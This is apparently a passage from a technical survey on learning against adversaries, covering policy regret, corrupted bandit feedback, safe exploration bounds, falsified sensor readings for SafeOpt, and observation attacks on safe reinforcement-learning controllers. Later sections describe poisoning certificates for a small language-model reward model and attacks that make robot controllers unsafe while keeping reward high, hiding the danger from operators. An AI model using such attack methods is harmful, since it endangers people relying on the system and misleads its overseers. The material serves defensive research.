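In a Markov game, which is an MDP where the opponent also acts, low policy regret can require an impractical amount of data even if the opponent's memory is limited. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that this can happen even with an opponent that has no memory, as long as it can change how it responds over time. It can also happen if the opponent's way of responding is fixed but the learner has exponentially many policies to choose from.

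*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gets a better rate by assuming more about the opponent. The opponent's response must be a fixed function of the learner's last $m$ policies, and must change only slightly when those policies change slightly. Like RHC-UCRL, the learner plans with the most favourable model that fits its data, but here the model also covers how the opponent responds. The learner keeps the resulting policy until the model no longer fits the data or the policy reaches its episode limit, which doubles each time. Policy regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible. The result also extends to opponents that respond to all of the learner's past policies, provided the influence of older policies decays geometrically.

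A perfectly rational poacher in the security games, who leaves area 1 as soon as its coverage rises above 75%, violates the assumption of small changes.

### Harm that nobody can undo

If the rover drives into a crater it can't climb out of, that one choice fixes its losses in every later round, just as it would against an opponent who punishes a single mistake forever. Limiting the opponent's memory amounts to assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake within $m$ rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari compare this limit to a condition studied in 2008 by Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter, who proved that a learner can eventually do well in environments that allow rapid recovery. Episodes serve a similar purpose, because each one starts afresh however badly the last one ended.

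Safe exploration matters most where recovery is impossible. After a rover crashes, all its actions are equally worthless, so ordinary regret stops growing. A learner could wreck the rover in the first round and still satisfy every bound on ordinary regret. Policy regret includes the loss from the crash, but no learner can keep policy regret low without some prior knowledge, such as SafeOpt's initial set of safe settings.

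### What the opponent gains by moving second

In all these results, the opponent causes real losses and the learner sees them correctly. If the opponent instead falsifies the reported losses, the guarantees also depend on whether it can see the learner's action in a round before falsifying that round's report.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* measures this advantage for linear bandits, where $d$ numbers describe each action and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In each round, the opponent has a plan $\epsilon_t(a)$ that gives, for every action $a$, the amount by which it will change the reported reward if the learner takes that action. If $a_t$ is the action taken, the two budgets are

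$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |\epsilon_t(a_t)| \ \text{ (strong)}, \qquad C_\infty = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{a} |\epsilon_t(a)| \ \text{ (weak)}.$$

An opponent that sees the learner's action before corrupting the feedback is equivalent to one that chooses in advance how to corrupt the feedback for every possible action, when only the corruption for the action taken counts toward its corruption budget.

Suppose a learner tries a certain action at random in 1% of 10,000 rounds, and the opponent wants to cancel the action's reward of 1 every time. An opponent that moves second needs a budget of about 100, while one that moves first has to plan the change in every round and needs a budget of 10,000.

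This protection requires the learner to be unpredictable. If the learner chooses actions by a fixed rule from its past readings, the opponent can predict the next action and plan a change for that action alone, so $C_\infty$ equals $C$. SafeOpt has this weakness because it always tests the setting with the widest interval. For linear bandits, *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* proves that no deterministic learner benefits from the opponent having to move first.

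Its own method draws actions at random from a distribution that stays fixed within each phase. After the phase, it discards any action whose estimated reward falls below the highest estimate by more than a margin that allows for chance and corruption. Earlier methods of this type specified only how many times to try each action in a phase, so the order could be predictable.

The table compares the best bounds for $d = 100$, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. "Empty" means the bound exceeds a million.

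| Corruption | True rewards | Regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Fixed, or chosen by an adversary | $d\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{d}\,C_\infty$ | 110,000 |
| Strong | Fixed | $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ | 200,000 |
| Strong | Chosen by an adversary (2024) | $\sqrt{d^3T} + dC$ | empty |
| Strong | Chosen by an adversary (October 2026) | $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ | 200,000 |

Each unit of corruption can therefore increase regret by up to about 100 units if the opponent moves second, and by up to about 10 if it moves first. Lower bounds show that neither factor can be much smaller. An opponent that falsifies one reading in a hundred by the full amount has a budget of 10,000, which is enough to make the strong bound vacuous.

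Whether the designer needs to know the budget $C$ also depends on the order of moves. Under weak corruption, not knowing $C$ worsens the bound by only a logarithmic factor. Under strong corruption, Ilija Bogunovic and colleagues proved in 2021 that no bound can grow linearly in $C$ for every $C$ at once. The bound of order $\sqrt{T} + C$ for tabular MDPs holds for an unknown $C$, so it requires the attacker to commit first.

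### Falsifying only the rare readings

The last row of the table gives Di and Gu's result. Their opponent adapts the true rewards to the learner's past actions and the false readings to the learner's current action.

Learners for adversarial rewards usually divide each reading by the probability of the action that produced it. If a learner takes an action 1% of the time and sees a reward of 0.5, it records 50. It records 0 for that action in all other rounds, so the average is correct. But if an opponent changes that reading by 1, the record shifts by 100. An opponent that has to choose the change before the learner acts can't know whether the learner will take the action, so the change takes effect only 1% of the time. An opponent that sees the action first can wait until the learner takes it, and then every change shifts the record by the full 100.

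Di and Gu's learner gives each action a *radius*, which limits how far any single reading can shift that action's estimate, whichever action the reading came from. The radii never shrink, so false readings totaling $C$ can shift an estimate by at most $3C$ times the final radius. The learner gives each action a bonus proportional to its radius and large enough to offset this shift, so false readings can't make the learner abandon a good action for long.

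The size of the bonus depends on $C$, so the learner must know the budget or an upper limit on it. Each unit by which the limit exceeds the budget raises the guaranteed loss by $d$, which is 100 in the example.

The guarantees still bound ordinary regret. If the opponent responded to a wrong first choice by setting all later true rewards to zero, the learner could earn nothing and still satisfy the bound.

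### Certificates against an attacker who watches the training

A *certificate* is a proved limit on the damage that a given amount of tampering can do to a particular learner. Earlier certificates for poisoned training data assumed that the attacker fixes a plan before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for computing certificates against an attacker who watches every update and chooses the next false data point accordingly.

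They treat the attacker's problem as an MDP. The state is the learner's current parameters $\theta$, the action is a false data point $z$, and the learner's update rule determines the next state. In each round, the learner receives the attacker's point with probability $\epsilon$ and an honest one otherwise. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average of some loss $\ell(\theta)$, such as the learner's prediction error.

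Finding the best attack is usually too hard, because there are infinitely many possible parameter values. But for *any* function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the attacker's long-run average is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\ \Big[\, \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\,\lambda(\theta') - \lambda(\theta) \,\Big],$$

where $\theta'$ is the result of the update. Over a long run, the changes in $\lambda$ average out to zero, so the average loss cannot exceed the largest value of the whole expression. The designer looks for a $\lambda$ that makes this value small.

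Suppose a learner estimates a quantity whose true value is 0 by moving its estimate $\theta$ a tenth of the way towards each new data point. All points lie between −1 and 1, and the honest ones average 0. The attacker supplies 5% of the points and wants the estimate to be as high as possible, so $\ell(\theta) = \theta$. With $\lambda = 0$, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. With $\lambda(\theta) = 10\theta$, an update changes $\lambda$ by $-\theta + 0.05z$ on average, where $z$ is the attacker's point. Adding $\ell(\theta)$ gives $0.05z$, so the bound is 0.05. No attacker can push the average estimate above this, however it adapts, and one that always reports 1 achieves exactly 0.05.

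The certificate limits the average, but not the estimate at any moment. If the learner moved halfway towards each point, the certificate would still be 0.05, but a single false point could raise the estimate from 0 to 0.5. This matters for a rover, which acts on its current estimate.

Bose and colleagues computed certificates for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They also used the certificates to choose a learner's learning rate and regularisation strength (how strongly training holds the weights near zero), looking for the values that best balanced ordinary loss and the certificate on similar tasks. On two-class image tasks with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, three kinds of attack always did less damage than the certificate allowed.

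They then applied the method to a reward model, which predicts how people would score a language model's answers. The data came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each answer has scores from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each prompt and answer into features, then reduced these to 30 numbers. The reward model was a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, so it had only 31 weights. For both helpfulness and correctness, badly chosen settings left the model vulnerable to adaptive attacks, while better settings gave lower certificates.

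Reward models for current language models are deep networks that can have billions of weights, and Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. Their certificates also assume that the honest data always come from the same distribution, whatever the learner does. But an exploring agent chooses where to collect its data, so an attacker could steer it towards places where it gets few honest readings.

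### Which bounds leave the reaction out

Whether a regret bound accounts for the opponent's reactions depends on what the opponent can change. If it can only falsify reports and the true rewards are fixed, its reactions don't change the true reward of any action, so ordinary regret on the true rewards equals policy regret. The bounds for limited corruption of fixed rewards and for verified rewards therefore account for these reactions, provided the opponent follows the assumed order of moves.

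When the opponent chooses the true rewards or losses, as it can against Exp3 and in Di and Gu's model, ordinary regret assumes it would have made the same choices whatever the learner did. Policy regret accounts for the opponent's reaction, but bounds on it require a limit on the opponent's memory and, in Markov games, further assumptions about how it responds. Policies planned against a best response and the certificates of Bose and colleagues bound the learner's result against an opponent that reacts as harmfully as its permitted manipulations allow, without any comparison in hindsight.

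## Does low total loss keep the learner safe while it explores?

Most guarantees for a learner under attack limit a total over the whole run, and a low total can include serious harm in single rounds. A bound of $\sqrt{T}$ on positive violation allows a total of 100 over 10,000 rounds. A learner can reach that total by exceeding the limit by 0.01 in every round, or by 1 in each of the first 100 rounds and never again. If an excess of 1 means a crash, the bound allows 100 crashes, and a rover is unlikely to survive even one. The violation bound for RHC-UCRL, which trains against its own opponent, also limits a total.

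A learner can have zero positive violation and still cause frequent harm, because positive violation measures the average cost of its mixture of actions. If one action's cost is 0.5 above the limit and another's is 0.5 below it, a learner that tosses a coin to choose between them each round has zero violation but takes the unsafe action about 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) give even weaker bounds in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, where an adversary chooses the losses and the environment has too many states to list in a table. Over $K$ episodes, their bounds on regret and violation are both of order $K^{3/4}$, or 1,000 for 10,000 episodes, and safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones in the violation total. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reject such cancellation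 because a car that avoids a collision does not undo an earlier crash.

### When the limits keep changing

A learner cannot keep even the totals low if an opponent controls the true costs. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved this in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* for a learner that sees honest feedback. They compare the learner with the best fixed mixture of actions that would have kept the average cost within the limit over the whole run. Their proof uses a game in which the learner and the opponent each have two actions and the average cost must not exceed 0. If the learner is a rover, for example, the opponent chooses the weather.

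| | Reward in calm weather | Cost in calm weather | Reward in a storm | Cost in a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive slowly | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If at most half of the rounds are stormy, a rover that always drives fast keeps its average cost at or below 0 and earns 1 per round. If every round is stormy, it has to drive slowly half the time and earns 0 on average. During a storm, the rover cannot determine which case it is in.

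The opponent exploits this uncertainty by keeping a storm going for as long as the rover has driven fast in more than three quarters of all rounds so far. If that share never falls to three quarters or less, the rover breaks the limit. Once it does, the opponent provides calm weather for as many rounds as the storm lasted, then starts another storm. At the end of each calm spell, exactly half of all rounds have been stormy, so the benchmark is 1 per round. The rover had driven fast in at most three quarters of the rounds when the storm ended, and the calm spell makes up at most half of the run, so its overall share of fast rounds is at most 7/8, and so is its average reward. If a calm spell ends at round 10,000, the regret is at least 1,250.

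Mannor and colleagues let safe rounds cancel unsafe ones, which makes the learner's task easier. Positive violation doesn't allow this cancelling, and under it low regret and low violation can conflict even without a clever opponent. Suppose 5,000 stormy rounds are followed by 5,000 calm ones. The benchmark drives fast throughout and earns 10,000, while exceeding the limit by 1 in every stormy round. If the rover drives fast in a share $a$ of the stormy rounds, its regret is at least $10{,}000(1-a)$ and its positive violation is at least $10{,}000a - 5{,}000$. These lower bounds add up to 5,000, so either regret or positive violation must be at least 2,500, even if the rover knows the weather in advance.

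In this game, a learner can still guarantee earning 1 minus the share of stormy rounds, on average per round, while keeping its average cost within the limit. If half of the rounds are stormy, it earns 1/2 per round instead of 1. Mannor and colleagues proved that with a single constraint no learner can guarantee more. Their method forecasts the opponent's next move and chooses the best permitted response. The forecasts have to be calibrated, which means that when they give a 70% chance of a storm, a storm follows 70% of the time.

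The later paper *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) changes the benchmark by comparing the learner with a strategy that stays within its budget over every window of $K$ rounds. With $K = 100$, such a strategy could not exceed its budget during 5,000 stormy rounds and make up for it in calm rounds much later.

Another approach guarantees only a fraction of the best reward. Suppose some strategy stays below the limit by at least $\rho$ in every round, and no cost exceeds the limit by more than 1. A mixture that gives the best strategy a weight of $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and this safer strategy the remaining weight stays within the limit in every round. For $\rho = 0.25$, this mixture guarantees only a fifth of the best reward.

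### Limits that change a little

The guarantees can weaken gradually as the limits go from fixed to arbitrary. Stradi and colleagues (2026) measure this change by $C$, the total distance over all rounds and actions between the true expected costs and the fixed costs that fit them best. The opponent can change the rewards by any amount without increasing $C$. An earlier bound, from *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024), also counts changes in the rewards, so the opponent can make it vacuous by changing the rewards alone.

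The 2026 learner estimates each action's average cost and subtracts a margin to allow for chance. It permits every mixture of actions whose reduced estimate is within the limit, and gradually shifts probability towards the permitted mixtures with the lowest losses. Its performance depends on the feedback it receives. The table gives the bounds and their values for $T = 10{,}000$ and $C = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

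| What the learner sees after each round | Regret | Value | Positive violation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses and costs of all actions | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 200 | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 200 |
| Loss of its own action, costs of all actions | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 200 | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 200 |
| Loss and cost of its own action only | $\sqrt{T} + C\sqrt{T}$ | 10,100 | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 200 |

The regret bound in the last row exceeds the largest possible regret, which is 10,000, so it says nothing.

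If the learner sees every action's cost, the adversary's changes affect its estimates less over time. After 5,000 rounds, changes totalling 100 can have shifted an average cost by at most 0.02. If the learner sees only the cost of the action it chooses, the same changes can raise the average cost of an action it has tried 100 times by 1. A good action can then appear to break the limit, and because the rewards are adversarial, the learner may have had no reason to try it more often.

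To limit this error, the learner begins by taking every action about $T^{\beta}$ times, where the designer chooses $\beta$. The regret is then of order $T^{\beta} + C\,T^{1-\beta}$, ignoring terms of order $\sqrt{T}$. The table assumes $\beta = 1/2$, or 100 tries of each action. With $\beta = 3/4$, the learner tries each action 1,000 times. The regret bound falls to 2,000, but the violation bound rises to 1,100 because the learner also tries the unsafe actions more often. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra regret is unavoidable when the learner sees only its own costs.

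The constants in these bounds are not small. For a learner that sees all costs, with $K$ actions, $m$ constraints and a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, the full violation bound is

$$V_T \le 2 + 2C + C\ln T + 16\sqrt{T \ln\frac{TKm}{\delta}}.$$

With two actions, one constraint and $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to about 7,200 for the same $T$ and $C$, out of a maximum of 10,000. The theorem describes how violation grows over very long runs but guarantees little for a run of this length.

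The method also permits an action until the readings show that it is unsafe, whereas SafeOpt excludes a setting until the readings show that it is safe. The 2024 method of Stradi and colleagues is even more permissive when it is given $C$. It widens its intervals to allow for changes in the costs and then permits every policy that might be within the limit, so it permits more when the costs might have changed more. This keeps the best policy available, but a rover that explores this way will drive onto any slope that it has not yet found to be dangerous.

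### If the readings are false

So far, $C$ has measured how much the true costs change, and no one has tampered with the readings. With a rewired slope sensor, the true costs stay fixed but the readings change. Stradi and colleagues do not treat that case, but their proof for a learner that sees all costs appears to cover it.

The proof splits the violation into two parts. The first is the total distance between the changing costs and the fixed costs that fit them best, which is at most $C$. The second is the violation the learner would have had under the fixed costs, which the proof shows is of order $\sqrt{T} + C$. If the fixed costs are the true ones and the changing costs are the false readings, with $C$ as the total falsification over all actions, then the second part is the true violation, and the same steps bound it.

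This argument requires the opponent to choose its falsification before the learner draws its action, as in the original model. It also requires some strategy to appear strictly safe in every round. An opponent can break the second condition by making every action look unsafe, which may leave the learner with no permitted mixture of actions. Even if both conditions hold, the argument gives only another bound on a total.

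### Safety in every episode, with honest costs

A learner can keep its expected cost within the limit in every episode, even if an adversary chooses the rewards, as long as the cost readings are not tampered with and vary randomly around fixed averages. Stradi and colleagues introduced a method that does this, S-OPS, in 2025. The learner has to know one policy that stays strictly below the limit, and what that policy costs. They argue that this is often realistic because many systems have a "do-nothing" policy, such as leaving the rover parked. They also cite a 2022 proof by Martino Bernasconi and colleagues that some such knowledge is necessary. Without further assumptions, no learner can combine sublinear regret with safety in every round, even in a simple bandit.

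Let the limit be $\alpha$ and the cost of the known policy $\beta$. In each episode, S-OPS does the following:

1. It picks a candidate policy that promises low losses and might be within the limit.
2. It computes a pessimistic estimate $w$ of the candidate's cost, which is an upper bound with high probability.
3. If $w$ is above the limit, it runs the known policy with probability $\lambda = (w-\alpha)/(w-\beta)$ and the candidate otherwise. If $w$ is within the limit, it runs the candidate.
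4. It updates its estimates from what it saw.

With a limit of 5, a known policy with cost 3 and a candidate with $w = 9$, the learner runs the known policy two thirds of the time and the candidate one third, so the average cost is at most $\tfrac23 \cdot 3 + \tfrac13 \cdot 9 = 5$. As the learner finds out more about the candidate, $w$ may fall to 6. The learner can then run the candidate two thirds of the time.

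The guarantee covers the expected cost *before* the random draw. If the learner then draws the candidate, the true expected cost of that episode may be 9. A learner can therefore be "safe in every episode" and still far exceed the limit in some of them, as long as those episodes were unlikely enough before the draw. This may be acceptable for a limit on energy use, but it gives little protection against crashes.

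The reward the learner gives up depends on the margin $d$ by which the known policy stays below the limit, which is 2 in the example. A parked rover may have a large margin, but a policy that does useful work often has a small one. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) presents a method, MA-OPS, that gives up less reward. It first uses the known policy to search safely for one with a larger margin, then uses that new policy as its fallback. If $\rho$ is the largest margin that any policy can have, the search takes about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes and finds a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$. The table compares the bounds for 10,000 episodes, $d = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, ignoring the size of the environment and other factors.

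| Method | Regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S-OPS, original proof | $\sqrt{T}/d^2$ | 10,000 |
| S-OPS, proof by Zuo and Stradi | $\sqrt{T}/d$ | 1,000 |
| MA-OPS | $\sqrt{T}/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$ | 220 |

Zuo and Stradi also proved that no safe learner can improve on the last of these by more than logarithmic factors. MA-OPS needs only an upper limit on the known policy's cost, whereas the original proof for S-OPS assumed that the learner knew the cost exactly. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends safety in every episode to linear models of large environments, and again assumes a strictly safe policy.

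If the learner knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, it has to find one by trial, and some episodes will break the limit. A third method from the 2025 paper keeps the total positive violation at order $1/\rho^4$, regardless of the number of episodes. This factor is 16 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 10,000 when $\rho = 0.1$.

All of these methods fail when the cost readings are false. In the example with a limit of 5, if the candidate's true cost is 9 and the opponent keeps the reading at 4, the estimate $w$ eventually falls below 5 and the learner runs the candidate in every episode.

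### Drawing on what a default action has earned

A known default action can also protect a learner from rewards that an opponent chooses. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) studies a company or a machine that already has a default with a fixed reward $\mu_0$ per round and wants to try alternatives. At every point in the run, the learner's total reward must be at least a share $1-\alpha$ of what the default would have earned by then:

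$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} X_{s,I_s} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The method runs an ordinary learner for adversarial rewards whenever the total would stay high enough even if the next reward were 0. Otherwise it plays the default. With $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner must average at least 0.45 per round. Each default round earns 0.05 more than required, and an experiment can fall 0.45 short, so the learner plays the default nine times before its first experiment.

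This caution adds relatively little regret because the learner builds up its reserve early. If the ordinary learner's regret is $\sqrt{t}$, the theorem implies that the caution adds at most about 420 rounds' worth of regret in this example, however long the run.

The learner has to know the default action, and the simplest version of the method also needs to know that action's reward. The resulting guarantee holds at every moment, but it covers the running total rather than each round. After 9,000 default rounds, the learner has a reserve of 450, which is enough to allow 1,000 consecutive rounds with a reward of 0. That may suit a company that must not run out of money, but a rover's safe days do not make up for a crash. The calculation also relies on accurately reported rewards, since an opponent who reports 0.5 for a worthless action can keep the recorded reserve growing while the real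 one runs out.

### SafeOpt with a falsified sensor

SafeOpt comes closest to what a rover needs, because it is designed to keep every test safe. But it uses its readings to predict which untested settings are safe, so one false reading can lead it to test an unsafe one.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, so the safety value can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. A setting has a true safety value of 0.1, but the opponent makes it read 0.5. After enough repeated readings, SafeOpt's lower bound for this setting is close to 0.5. SafeOpt then certifies a setting 0.3 away as safe, because $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ is above the threshold. The true value there may be as low as $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, so the learner's next test may be unsafe.

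The opponent does not have to keep corrupting the feedback. In the original algorithm, as Fiedler and colleagues describe it, each new confidence interval can only narrow the previous one, so a setting's lower bound never falls. The learner also never removes a setting from the certified set. Once false readings have raised a lower bound, later uncorrupted readings cannot correct the error.

Subtracting the largest possible falsification restores safety. This is the rule behind LoSBO, the variant by Fiedler and colleagues that assumes only a limit $E$ on each reading's error. With $E = 0.4$, the reading of 0.5 counts as 0.1, and the learner certifies only points within a distance of 0.1, all of which are safe. For a tested setting $x_t$ with reading $y_t$ and a newly certified setting $x$, the whole proof is

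$$f(x) \ \ge\ f(x_t) - L\,d(x_t,x) \ \ge\ y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ \ge\ h.$$

The guarantee therefore holds even if the opponent watches every test before choosing each false reading. Fiedler and colleagues do not state this as a theorem, however, and wrote only about measurement noise. They note that control engineers have long used the same argument to estimate unknown systems from readings with bounded errors.

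Subtracting 0.4 from each reading may stop exploration. If the learner knows only that the setting with a true value of 0.1 is safe, an unaltered reading of 0.1 counts as −0.3, and the learner cannot use it to certify any setting. The opponent can make this worse by *lowering* readings. If it subtracts 0.4 from each one and the learner subtracts another 0.4, the learner cannot expand from any setting whose true value is below 0.8. Repeating the test does not help, because the opponent can falsify every reading by the same amount.

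Without further information, no algorithm could be less cautious and still guarantee safety. When LoSBO does not certify a setting, some function consistent with the readings, the Lipschitz constant and the limit on errors makes that setting unsafe. A learner that tested it anyway would be assuming that no such function is the true one.

Fiedler and colleagues measured how caution affects exploration under ordinary noise. They ran each method 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions. SafeOpt needs an upper limit on how complicated the function is, and the correct value here was 10. They measured performance as the distance from the threshold to the value of the best setting found, divided by the distance from the threshold to the best possible value.

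| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe test | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, rule of thumb | 1.9% | 4.0% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, limit of 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, limit of 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, limit of 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 91% |

LoSBO did best on every measure, but the errors in these tests were at most 0.01, and LoSBO subtracted only 0.02. The results are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an opponent who can shift readings by a large amount. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO will find a good setting, and they suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases.

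They subtracted twice the largest error to avoid false alarms. Otherwise, LoSBO may test a setting that is barely safe, receive a reading below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. An opponent could use such stops to disable the rover without endangering it.

### Where the limit on falsification comes from

LoSBO's guarantee depends on accurate values of $L$ and $E$. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests taking $L$ from physical knowledge or accurate simulations. Estimating it from the readings is risky even without an opponent, because the learner would need to take those readings safely before it knew $L$. An opponent could also flatten the readings, making the terrain appear to change more slowly than it does.

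$E$ is harder to justify because no one can sample what an opponent will do. By contrast, engineers can measure a sensor's ordinary errors, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives its error limits by sampling the noise directly.

Clipping readings to the range of possible values is one way to guarantee a limit on their error. Di and Gu note that clipping caps the effective corruption in each round, which is enough for their bounds on regret. But it does not help the learner ensure that every round is safe. If true values lie between −1 and 1, a clipped reading can still be off by as much as 2. Even the best reading, 1, then shows only that the true value is at least −1, so the learner never certifies any action as safe. A useful limit has to come from something the opponent cannot alter, such as a second sensor that would expose larger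 errors.

Fiedler and colleagues remark that the proof still works if the limit $E$ varies with the place, the time and the direction of the error. Only readings that are too high matter for safety. If the designer has secured the sensor in some places, the learner can subtract very little there and subtract more where the opponent can interfere.

If the limit is on the *total* falsification instead, repeated readings do help. Suppose a known safe setting has an average reading of 0.6, and an opponent can alter readings by at most 100 in total. After 500 readings, the average is off by at most 0.2, so apart from random noise, the true value is at least 0.4, and the learner can certify points within a distance of 0.4. With fewer than 167 readings, it could certify nothing. The wider intervals for Gaussian processes that allow for corruption work on the same principle. They have been used to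 find good settings, but SafeOpt could use them to certify safe ones. With high probability, every test should then be safe, even if the opponent sees each test before falsifying the reading. However, this works only if the designer knows the limit in advance and the opponent never exceeds it.

Without a limit of either kind, no learner can solve the problem from those readings alone. The opponent can make an unsafe neighbouring setting look exactly like a safe one, so a learner that must stay safe can never leave the settings that the engineers certified beforehand.

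## Do controllers trained to be safe withstand falsified observations?

Robots that rely on cameras or many sensors often run on neural networks, which engineers train in a simulator to respect a cost limit and then freeze. A frozen controller no longer learns, so false rewards cannot affect it, but an opponent can still falsify its observations. In state $s$, the controller receives $\tilde s$, in which each sensor value is off by at most $\epsilon$, and acts as if $\tilde s$ were the true state. This matters for exploration too, because a learner's known safe policy is a poor fallback if false observations can make it unsafe.

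McMahan and colleagues' proof that even a near-optimal defence is NP-hard to compute applies here, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Why the best controllers run close to the limit

Liu, Guo and colleagues began this line of research with *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022). They call a task *tempting* if some policy that breaks the cost limit earns more reward than the best safe policy. They proved that the best safe policy in such a task has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, provided that policies may randomise between two ways of behaving.

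Suppose the average cost must not exceed 5 per episode. Policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, and policy B earns 20 at a cost of 9. A controller that uses B in one episode out of five and A in the rest has an average cost of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5 and an average reward of 12, so A cannot be the best safe policy. Training that maximises reward therefore raises the average cost to the limit, where a small error about the state can take the controller over it.

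Liu and colleagues also bound the expected cost under attack:

$$\kappa + 2hC_m\,L\epsilon\,(1 + 4h\gamma\,L\epsilon)\,(p + h\gamma), \qquad h = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the limit, $C_m$ the highest cost of a single step, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $p$ the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. $L$ measures how sharply the controller's action probabilities change with its observations. The formula suggests designing smooth controllers that stay well away from unsafe states, but it is far too loose to serve as a guarantee. With $L = 1$, $C_m = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is more than 20,000, although the discounted cost can never exceed 100.

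### Attacks that leave the reward intact

Liu and colleagues tested simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost if it crosses either or exceeds a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area.

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learners mostly tried to reduce the reward. This can backfire against a safe controller, because a robot that performs badly may also stay away from danger. Liu and colleagues therefore designed two other attacks. One chooses the false observation that leads to the action with the highest predicted cost, and the other does the same for predicted reward.

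The maximum-reward attack can make a controller unsafe while raising its reward. If the reward rises above that of the best safe policy, the controller must be breaking the limit, but an operator who monitors only task performance would see a robot doing unusually well. In Car-Run, false observations within 0.05 of the truth raised the average cost per episode from 0.16 to 184, while the reward rose from 561 to 625. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, however, the reward fell sharply under this attack, which could alert an operator.

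As a defence, Liu and colleagues train the controller under attack. They start with small changes to the observations and gradually increase them, because a strong attack at the start could prevent the controller from exploring. The table shows the results of training against the maximum-reward attack. Each cost under attack is the higher of the two attacks' costs.

| Task | Cost without attack | Cost under attack | Cost under attack after training | Reward given up when nobody attacks |
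|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone-Run | 0 | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 89 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 24 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 81 | 5.7 | 34% |

Practising with random noise was no substitute. In Car-Run, a controller trained that way still had a cost of 184 under attack.

In theory, a controller that stays within the limit under the strongest possible maximum-cost attack is safe against every attack of the same size. Liu and colleagues could only approximate that attack, using the gradients of learned predictions. The low costs in the table therefore show only that the controllers resisted these particular attacks, and a better attack might still succeed.

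### An attacker who has never seen inside the controller

Liu and colleagues' attacker can read the controller's network and its predictions of reward and cost. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* that an attacker without this access can still do a lot of harm. Their attacker builds substitute models using 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and practice in the same kind of environment. It then alters the real controller's observations without first testing any alteration on that controller.

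The table gives the mean cost per episode. The first four tasks use controllers that Liu and colleagues released. MetaDrive is a driving simulator where only speeding adds to the cost.

| Task | No attack | Smallest changes tested | Largest changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
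| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

An episode of CarRun lasts at most 300 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, so a total cost of 257 means the car was breaking a limit most of the time. In MetaDrive, the reward under attack stayed between 247 and 256, compared with 256.5 without it. The attack was weaker when the changes to the observations were small, and in three of 15 conditions it did no better than random noise.

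Even these totals can understate the danger, because an episode that ends early accumulates cost over fewer steps. When Fan and colleagues allowed larger changes in DroneCircle than those in the table, the share of episodes that ended early rose to 94%. The total cost fell, although the cost *per step* kept rising.

Keeping a controller's own recordings secret offers little protection, because the attack worked about equally well with recordings of a different safe controller on the same task. The attack also worked on a small physical robot driving around an indoor track, where the attacker altered the processed camera and speed data. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of the 5 runs with random noise of the same size and none of the 20 without an attack.

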